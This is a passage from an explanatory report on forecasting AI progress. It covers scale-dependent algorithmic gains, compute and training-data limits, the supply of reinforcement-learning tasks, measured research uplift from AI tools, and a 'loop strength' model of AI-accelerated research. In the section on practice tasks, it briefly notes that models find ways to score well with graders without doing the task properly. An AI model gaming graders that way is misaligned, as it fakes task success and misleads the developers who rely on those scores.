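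A better balance between model size and training text also pays off mainly at scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas and extrapolated their other results to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Source of efficiency, relative to an LSTM | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold |
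| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Gains that grow with scale make up 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same discoveries may yield only a 20-fold gain.

The total for 2023 is very uncertain because it is extrapolated a long way from tiny models, and a small error in the LSTM slope would change it considerably. Engineers also spent years learning how to scale transformers and never put the same work into LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have done better. The study leaves out improved data, reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. Its total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain Ho estimated for 2012 to 2023, and the missing inputs could account for some of that difference.

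Because of this dependence on scale, the growth of A also depends on the baseline method. Suppose developers keep using a "mixture of experts" transformer, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, and raise their training compute 4.1-fold a year. The design's efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster using the LSTM as the baseline would therefore record steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had discovered anything new.

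In this example, measured A rises with roughly the cube root of training compute (T). If T grew only 1.5-fold a year, apparent progress would fall from 63 to about 15 per cent a year, even if research did not change.

### Algorithms waiting for compute

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T.

As long as A is smaller than T, capability is the usual product, A × T. Once A overtakes T, capability stays at T² until the lab has more training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Doubling A leaves C at 10,000, doubling T raises it to 20,000, and doubling both raises it to 40,000. Even if many AI researchers made major algorithmic discoveries, the models would not improve until new data centres opened.

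Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year, so the evidence for scale-dependent gains does not show that research has to work this way. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that needed compute they would never get, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, labs could look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call it directed technical change when researchers look for improvements that save whatever is scarce.

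Historical data cannot settle the matter, because compute grew throughout the period they cover. The reply makes a permanent halt less likely, but redirecting research would take time, and the new methods might be harder to find. For a forecast of a few years, it is safer to assume that A will grow more slowly once T stops growing.

Scale-dependent gains are also hard to discover, because the best method at large scale may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test. A lab then needs larger experiments as its models grow, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their frontier-experiment version. So evidence for scale-dependent gains is also some evidence that labour cannot easily replace compute.

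### Why a slowdown hits twice

Effective compute is A × T, so its growth rate is g_T + g_A. A slowdown in compute lowers g_T as soon as training runs grow more slowly. It also slows the growth of experiment compute, which lowers g_A more gradually because research already under way keeps A growing for a while.

The earlier example lab shows the difference in timing. Let r be 1, let experiment compute be the only research input, and let T, E and A each triple every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year and doubles every 3.8 months. If growth in T and E slows to 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time immediately rises to 5.5 months, while A is still tripling every year. As growth in A slows too, the doubling time rises towards 10.3 months.

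| Growth of effective compute | Old trend | After the slowdown, steep case | After the slowdown, gentle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 9-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Five years | 59,000-fold | 143-fold | 252-fold |

λ and β are both 1 in the steep case and both 0.5 in the gentle case. The slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured between effective compute and the time horizon converts these gains into task lengths. Over five years, the horizon grows about 150-fold on the old trend, compared with 10-fold or 12-fold after the slowdown.

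If some algorithmic gains depend on scale, the part of g_A that comes from them falls as soon as g_T does. The delay before A slows would then preserve less of the growth than the table shows.

A lab can postpone the first effect by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. Raising the share for final runs from 10 to 50 per cent would increase T fivefold with total research compute fixed, but it would cut the compute for experiments by 44 per cent. Because T has grown fivefold a year in recent years, the shift would keep it on trend for only one more year. A forecaster should therefore look at total research compute as well as the largest training run.

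### What OpenAI's spending plans imply for time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues turned this reasoning into a forecast. They assumed that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, g, and that A has reached its long-run pace, which is r times g. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

0.454 × (1 + r) × g.

Everything except g is constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon's doubling time doubles. The forecast doesn't need a separate estimate of r, because the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025 already includes it.

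For past compute, they used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used the company's own spending forecasts up to 2030, reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–30 rate after that. They also assumed that the cost of chips per operation would keep falling at its past rate.

On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028, which delays a one-month horizon by the four and seven years mentioned earlier. A one-week horizon at 50 per cent success comes only about two years late. These delays could be underestimates. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening they had found among the largest models, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

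Leaving out human researchers has only a small effect on the result. If staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when researchers are left out. But the model also leaves out AI research labour, so it cannot show an acceleration driven by AI systems on fixed hardware. In CES terms it is close to σ = 0, where labour cannot substitute for compute. If labour can in fact replace experiments, the delays would be shorter.

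The assumption that training and experiment compute grow together did not hold at OpenAI in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, the company's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion, while its flagship's final training run got smaller. Whitfill and colleagues note that unequal growth would not matter if the ratio of experiment to training compute equalled r. If 90% of that compute went to experiments and 10% to training, r would have to be 9, far above any of the estimates for AI.

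The forecast dates are also outdated, because the horizon has grown much faster than the seven-month doubling time they were based on. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027. A slowdown that began in 2028 would be too late to delay that milestone. On the same trend, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in autumn 2028, so the slowdown could still affect that date.

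### Compute growth in 2026

Growth in compute at the leading labs has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or about fourfold a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

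OpenAI also expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses 12 gigawatts as an example. Electrical power would then grow 2.5-fold a year, slower than the threefold growth of 2024 and 2025, but computing power would grow faster than electrical power because newer chips use less energy per operation. These plans broadly fit the early part of the path that Whitfill and colleagues assumed, in which growth is fast until about 2028.

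Only part of this growth goes to research. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024, but only about half in 2025, because serving customers took a larger share. Its spending on compute for research and development rose 1.8-fold in that time. If chips also became 30 per cent more cost-effective, in line with the long-run trend, research compute grew about 2.3-fold, while the company's total capacity grew fourfold. A forecaster who uses total chips as a proxy for experiment compute may therefore overestimate the growth of research effort and underestimate r.

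The global supply of compute is growing more slowly than OpenAI's share of it. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

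Leading labs can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20 per cent and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's total. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

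A slowdown around the end of the decade is therefore likely unless AI transforms the economy first, but its size is much less certain. Under the proportional rule, a 3.6-month doubling time lengthens to 4.5 months if compute growth falls from fourfold to threefold a year, and to 7.2 months if it falls to twofold. The rule could overstate the slowdown if some of the recent speed-up in the time horizon's growth came from AI help or the shift to reinforcement learning, since neither depends only on the growth of total compute.

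## Add the limit set by data and find which input binds first

A lab that quadruples its chips also needs more training data. The amount of text limits how much the lab gains from additional training compute (T). Measured algorithmic efficiency (A) partly reflects the quality of that text and of the tasks a model practises on. A forecaster who projects T and A without considering data assumes the supply of data will keep up with both.

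### A model that outgrows its text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced the usual method. They trained more than 400 language models on 5 to 500 billion tokens (pieces of text, each about 0.8 of an English word) and fitted one equation to the results:

L = c + a / N^p + b / D^q

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant c is the loss from the part of language that no model can predict. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed T has to trade model size against text. As T grows, raising N and D at about the same rate gives the lowest loss.

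For years, developers trained models that were too large for the amount of data they used. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used as much compute as Gopher had needed to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher.

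The original constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had made the printed values worse. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla itself used 20. Their new fit agrees with the 20:

L = 1.8172 + 482 / N^0.3478 + 2085 / D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.081 and the third is 0.075. If the training text now runs out, all additional compute goes into a bigger model. Each doubling of compute then doubles N, which divides the second term by 1.27 and leaves the third unchanged.

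| Doubling of compute | Parameters afterwards | Fall in loss, text fixed | Fall in loss, text growing with the model | Worth in balanced doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 140 billion | 0.0175 | 0.0182 | 0.96 |
| Second | 280 billion | 0.0137 | 0.0161 | 0.84 |
| Third | 560 billion | 0.0108 | 0.0142 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 1.1 trillion | 0.0085 | 0.0126 | 0.62 |
| Fifth | 2.2 trillion | 0.0067 | 0.0111 | 0.52 |

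The last column, which shows how much balanced growth would bring the same improvement, is the better guide because each successive fall in loss is smaller even when there is enough text. The total never exceeds about six doublings, so even an infinitely large model trained on this text would only match the improvement from a balanced 60-fold increase in compute.

If T kept growing fivefold a year after the text ran out, that growth would be worth 4.1-fold in the first year, 2.7-fold in the second, 1.9-fold in the third and 1.5-fold in the fourth. A projection of effective compute would use these numbers for T. A forecaster could easily miss the first year's loss because it is small.

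In practice, developers train smaller models on far more text than the balance point, because small models are cheaper to run. They use up the text sooner, but enlarging the model then helps them more at first. The equation is based on data from models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to larger models is extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) tests a newer form of the law. On one collection of training runs, the newer form's errors in distant extrapolation were 6 per cent smaller than the Chinchilla form's when both used all the data, and 84 per cent smaller when both used only a limited part of it.

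### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They think developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of it without hurting their models, and that training on the same text several times can have the same effect as training on up to five times as much text. With both adjustments, Epoch AI's summary of the revised study puts the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens (100 to 1,000 trillion).

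The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. This is close to the rate balanced training requires, which is the square root of five, or 2.2-fold, when T grows fivefold. At 2.4-fold a year, a training set would reach 58 trillion tokens in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also get 2028 as the median date for training sets to match the stock of public human text, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

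Finding more text would not delay the date much. The web grows by at most about 10 per cent a year, and doubling the stock of text would postpone the date by less than ten months. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates that stored emails contain 1,200 trillion tokens and stored instant messages 650 trillion. If developers could use all of these private messages, and all were good training text, they would gain a little over two years.

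Models can also write training text for other models. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) objects that nobody can reliably verify such text on open-ended subjects and that it is less varied than human writing. The first objection is much weaker in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Algorithms that learn more from each token would also relieve a data shortage. Ho attributed 17 per cent of the improvement between a 2012 language model and GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, 2 per cent to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and more text. If all of the 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency applied to data, it would exceed the 2.2-fold growth that balanced training needs, so text would never run short. Cunningham and colleagues mention this finding as a reason to think that data will not be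 a bottleneck.

Ho's method cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training text. This matters because a better algorithm also works on next year's data, while a developer can only remove the junk from a web page once.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the gain came from the training text. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes to training on more text, chosen for the abilities that developers test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions. Millidge says his case is based on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment that would train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

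Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment much like this. The team trained small models using combinations of training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. This supports Millidge, at least for small models. But the two gains overlap. Together they come to about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give, so the total can't be divided neatly between data and methods.

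Large models may benefit less from careful selection because they can also learn from mediocre text. The experiment also leaves out model research's role in making huge training runs possible, and any gains that depend on scale. Epoch AI also doubts Millidge's argument because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained to imitate others still found very fast progress.

Most of the newer text collections in the experiment are better selections from the same web crawl. This is worrying for a projection because a forecaster who extends the past growth of A assumes that developers will keep finding new sources of better data. In the experiment, newer methods alone gave only a 1.24-fold gain a year.

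### Tasks for models to practise on

Reinforcement learning needs much less text, but it needs tasks, each with a grader and an environment for the model to work in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes all of Claude Opus 5.5's improvement over Opus 5 to training after the first stage, which includes reinforcement learning. In Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), a manager at Scale AI, a large data supplier, says reinforcement learning rose from probably less than a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in six months.

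Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for Epoch AI and report that creating tasks and environments is a key bottleneck. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, a copy of a website about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack perhaps $300,000. Labs can afford these prices. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. For comparison, OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026.

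Quality is harder to buy, because models find ways to score well with the graders without doing the task properly, and suppliers told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work was harder than hiring them. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes similar problems in China. A complete record of someone doing a piece of office work can sell for about 10,000 yuan there, and labs have begun to measure whether the data they buy improves their models and have blacklisted some suppliers. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in which 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks checked had serious faults.

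Tasks also stop being useful once a model can do them reliably, because it learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. One researcher suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. The stock of useful tasks therefore shrinks as models improve, and the replacements have to be harder.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers have to pay for high-quality tasks because compute and tasks are complements. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task. Five runs cost $2,400, so saving money with a bad $100 task makes little sense. All three work for Mechanize, which sells such tasks. Their token price is what customers pay, so a lab's own cost is probably lower, but the point about complements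 still holds at a lower price.

Automation could supply more tasks. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) synthesised 45,320 coding environments in *daVinci-Env*, which would cost $9 million to $91 million at the usual price per task. Coding is the easiest case, because existing projects come with tests that can grade the model. Grading a slide deck may take a panel of consultants and designers.

Moving from text to tasks also requires more compute. In ordinary training, the model gets a token's worth of information to learn from with every token it produces. On a task, it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any feedback, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out.

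### Why progress comes in spurts

An input slows progress only when the other inputs outrun it. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a training process that has two necessary parts, whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two parts. Suppose both start at 2, so that A is 1 and each part takes half the compute. AI research tools then triple A2 every year but don't improve A1, which stays at 2 until researchers find a way to raise it tenfold in the fourth year.

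| Year | A1 | A2 | A | Growth of A over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 50 per cent |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 1.8 | 20 per cent |
| 3 | 2 | 54 | 1.9 | 7 per cent |
| 4 | 20 | 162 | 17.8 | 9.2-fold |
| 5 | 20 | 486 | 19.2 | 8 per cent |

A2 improves at the same rate throughout, but overall progress almost stops, jumps and almost stops again. By the third year the first part takes 96 per cent of the compute, so even a perfect second part would hardly help. The gains in A2 still mattered, because without them the breakthrough in A1 would have raised A by a factor of less than two.

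Fitting a doubling time to the first year would greatly overestimate progress over the next two, and fitting it to the third year would fail to predict the jump. The formula treats the two parts as strict complements. If one could partly replace the other, as labour may be able to replace experiment compute, the swings would be smaller.

### Finding the input that binds first

To find the next limit, a forecaster can estimate how fast each input has to grow to keep progress on trend and how fast its supply can grow, including any unused stock. The forecaster also has to consider substitutes and lead time, which is how long it takes to get more of an input once a shortage appears. The first input whose supply falls behind what is needed, even with substitutes, limits the pace of progress. Its shortage usually reduces the need for the other inputs, so the forecaster has to recalculate when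 they would run short.

A forum post that shared Millidge's essay under the same title, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, predicts that text will run out and the industry will need new chip factories between 2028 and 2031, making progress slower than people expect. To test this scenario, we can assume that T grows fivefold a year until the start of 2028 and twofold a year after that.

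| Input | Growth needed for the old trend | Likely supply | Substitutes | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold a year | 5-fold until 2028, then 2-fold | better algorithms | years |
| Text | 2.2-fold a year | 300 trillion tokens, growing up to 10 per cent a year | private and synthetic text | little new text at any price |
| Practice tasks | roughly in line with compute for reinforcement learning | spending perhaps up 3- to 4-fold a year | synthesised environments, longer tasks | months |

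(The growth in spending on tasks is Millidge's guess for spending on data labelling in general, and the lead times are rough.)

Practice tasks are the first input to fall short of demand, since labs already struggle to get enough good ones. But the lead time is short. METR's time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, so the shortage has not visibly slowed progress on the kind of work METR tests. The shortage may matter more for work that is hard to grade.

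Compute is the next limit, and it binds in 2028. If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year until then, they will hold about 210 trillion tokens, which is less than the central estimate of the stock of text. The slowdown in compute then cuts growth in the need for new text from 2.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Text would therefore run out around the end of 2028, rather than in the spring of that year without the slowdown. With a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, the date would move from autumn 2029 to the middle of 2032.

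Even after the text runs out, the lack of it has little effect in this scenario. Twofold growth in T is one doubling a year, so the table for Chinchilla applies directly. The growth is equivalent to 1.94-fold in the first year, 1.79-fold in the second and 1.66-fold in the third. The drop from fivefold to twofold growth has a far larger effect. The two shortages in the forum post may well arrive together, but a forecaster should not subtract the full effect of each. The same applies to forecasters who make a separate allowance for data, as Eli Lifland does.

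Suppose instead that AI companies earn enough to keep T growing fivefold a year. Text then runs out in the spring of 2028, and by the third year without new text, fivefold growth in T is worth less than twofold. Labs would have a strong reason to move that compute to reinforcement learning, which would need many more good tasks.

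## Add partial help from AI systems

Shortages of compute and data slow research whether people or AI systems do it. But AI systems also speed research up by adding to research effort (R). Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. A large uplift on one task usually becomes a much smaller one for the whole lab.

### From lines of code to research effort

Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding, and a project takes her ten days. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes 0.6 days instead of five. The other five days of work remain, so she finishes the project 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double her output. If AI makes a share b of the work g times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

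1 / (1 − b + b/g).

This formula assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. But when code becomes easier to produce, a researcher may build a simulation where she would once have reasoned on paper, and so benefit more from the easier coding.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If projects need code and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding can complete at most twice as many projects, and therefore needs at most twice as much code. So either code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code is of little use.

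Kwa (2026) calculates what the eightfold rise implies if the code is as useful as before. He combines code and other work in the same kind of CES function that economists use for labour and compute, and assumes that AI helps only with code. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, the uplift for researchers is 8^b, which is 2.8 when b is one half. Other values of σ hardly change it:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
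|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83 per cent | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times the code then requires an enormous speed-up, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel, but only because the eightfold rise in output happens to be close to e², or about 7.4.

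The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters far more. Kwa sets it at one half for simplicity and says he is quite unsure of it. The uplift would be 1.9 at 30 per cent and 4.3 at 70 per cent.

The bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If AI speeds up routine code much more than the code that matters most, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code. In an early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in code and an uplift of about 2. Researchers may also build things they barely need, or write code because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though he notes that some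 of his colleagues at METR disagree. Help with tasks other than coding would push the estimate up.

A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 for researchers raises research effort by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.8. With the weight of one third that Ho and Whitfill give to labour, the factor is 1.4. An eightfold rise in code therefore corresponds to perhaps 40 to 80 per cent more research effort, and less if the code is padded. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two.

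### What workers report and what trials find

Randomised trials are the most direct way to measure uplift, but they have become hard to run. In its first trial, in early 2025, METR randomly assigned the tasks of 16 experienced open-source developers to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 per cent), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

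METR (2026) repeated the trial, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less time, and that interval also included zero. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Because AI would probably have helped most with the missing people and tasks, METR considers the results a likely lower bound on the time AI saves.

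Surveys are easier to run, but their results depend on what they ask. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more value they produced with it. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The speedup is larger than the gain in value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that removed nearly all errors of one kind. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but the company would probably not have spent that much of an engineer's time on it.

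METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has the same problem. It used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken without AI. The estimated savings for seven METR staff ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but they cover only the tasks for which the staff had chosen to use the tool.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the gap between believed and measured gains in the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded.

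The AI companies' own figures vary just as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what Anthropic meant by the fourfold gain in its March 2026 poll. Read literally, the figure means that Anthropic would value having AI as much as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it. The post also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in February put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier. In a small staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, the median answer was a doubling of productivity. Amodei was probably describing the pace of the company, and the staff their individual output. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

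Given this evidence, a reasonable estimate of researcher uplift at a lab in the first half of 2026 is 2, with a range of 1.4 to 3.

### Loop strength

AI help raises the long-run pace of progress only if the uplift keeps growing. A fixed uplift, however large, has a temporary effect on the pace. Take the example lab that triples both algorithmic efficiency (A) and research effort every year, so that the return to research (r) is 1. If AI doubles the lab's effort today and never improves, progress speeds up for a while, then returns to its old rate because further gains take more effort as A rises. The lab ends up one doubling of A ahead of the old trend and reaches every later milestone 7.6 months early.

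It does keep growing if better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which then adds more to research effort. Two more quantities describe this loop:

- u is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability (C) rises by 1 per cent.
- v is the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by 1 per cent.

A gain of 1 per cent in A raises capability by v per cent and research effort by u × v per cent. In the long run that extra effort raises A by a further r × u × v per cent. This product is the loop strength:

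m = r · u · v

The long-run growth of A follows from three equations. Research effort grows because of outside inputs, such as people and experiment compute, and because of better AI. Writing g_x for the growth that the outside inputs produce on their own,

g_R = g_x + u · g_C.

Capability depends on effective compute (A × T), so

g_C = v · (g_A + g_T).

On a steady path g_A = r · g_R. Substituting the first two equations into this one gives

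g_A = r · g_x + m · (g_A + g_T),

and solving for g_A gives

g_A = (r · g_x + m · g_T) / (1 − m).

Training compute (T) appears here because a larger training run produces a better AI researcher even if the algorithms stay the same. Adding g_T to both sides shows that effective compute grows at (r · g_x + g_T) / (1 − m). The loop therefore multiplies the growth rate of effective compute by 1 / (1 − m), regardless of how fast the other inputs grow.

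As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose r is 1, outside research inputs triple every year, and training compute grows 4.5-fold every year. Then g_x is ln 3 and g_T is ln 4.5.

| Loop strength (m) | Yearly growth of A | Doubling time of A | Yearly growth of effective compute | Doubling time of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 13.5-fold | 3.2 months |
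| 0.1 | 4-fold | 6.0 months | 18-fold | 2.9 months |
| 0.3 | 9.2-fold | 3.8 months | 41-fold | 2.2 months |
| 0.6 | 149-fold | 1.7 months | 670-fold | 1.3 months |

At a loop strength of 0.3, A grows about twice as fast and effective compute grows 1.4 times as fast. A loop strength well below one can therefore make a large difference, but progress takes time to reach the new rate. If m jumped from 0 to 0.3 today, the doubling time of A after a year would be 4.6 months in the steep case (β = 1) and 5.5 months in the gentle case (β = 0.5), compared with 3.8 months in the long run.

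A weak loop, with m below 1, cannot keep the acceleration going by itself. If people, chips and training compute all stop growing, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero. AI help still slows the decline in growth, because it lowers the effective diminishing returns exponent from β to β(1 − m). With β = 1 and m = 0.3, each doubling of A takes 1.6 times as long as the one before, instead of twice as long. At m = 1 the doubling time would stay constant, and above 1 it would shrink, so the acceleration would sustain itself.

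Loop strength as defined here leaves out the revenue that better AI earns, which pays for more chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops in a longer version of their model, but expect them to be slower. Company spending plans already reflect the revenue that managers expect, so a forecaster who uses those plans for g_x and g_T in a projection over a few years would count that revenue twice by adding a separate economic loop.

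### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition that m exceeds 1. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so u is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of A | 3-fold a year | Ho's estimate for the first stage of training |
| Growth of research effort | 3-fold a year | rounded growth of staff and chips |
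| r | ln 3 / ln 3 = 1 | ratio of the two growth rates |
| v | 6.5 | ECI points gained when training compute rises by a factor of e |
| Threshold for u | 1 / 6.5 = 0.15 | the value at which m is 1 |
| Gain in ECI | 16 points | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Gain in productivity | 4-fold | Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll |
| Rough value of u | ln 4 / 16 = 0.09 | average over the 16 points |

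Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by 15 per cent to reach the threshold. The recent average of 9 per cent, together with the other inputs, implies a loop strength of 0.56.

For the past, 9 per cent is probably too high. The fourfold gain is a self-report, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. It also describes the output of researchers, but u should measure the whole of research effort, including compute. Applying Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour lowers the result a great deal:

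| Researcher uplift since early 2025 | Rise in research effort per ECI point | Loop strength, with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, with no allowance for compute | 9 per cent | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4.9 per cent | 0.31 |
| 2.83 | 3.6 per cent | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2.4 per cent | 0.15 |

(All rows assume no uplift when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. The poll asked about Mythos Preview, a different model from Opus 4.8, so the uplift and the ECI gain do not match exactly.)

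The 9 per cent figure could be too low for the present, because it averages over a period in which the effect was rising. Merged code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the return over those points would have been 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. The poll also dates from March 2026, before the last of these rises.

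METR's survey respondents, most of whom do not work at frontier labs, seem to expect the opposite. They put the value of AI help at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold in March 2027. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the value grows by 3 per cent per point in the first year and under 2 per cent in the second. The respondents may be bad at forecasting, but their answers are a reason not to assume that u will rise.

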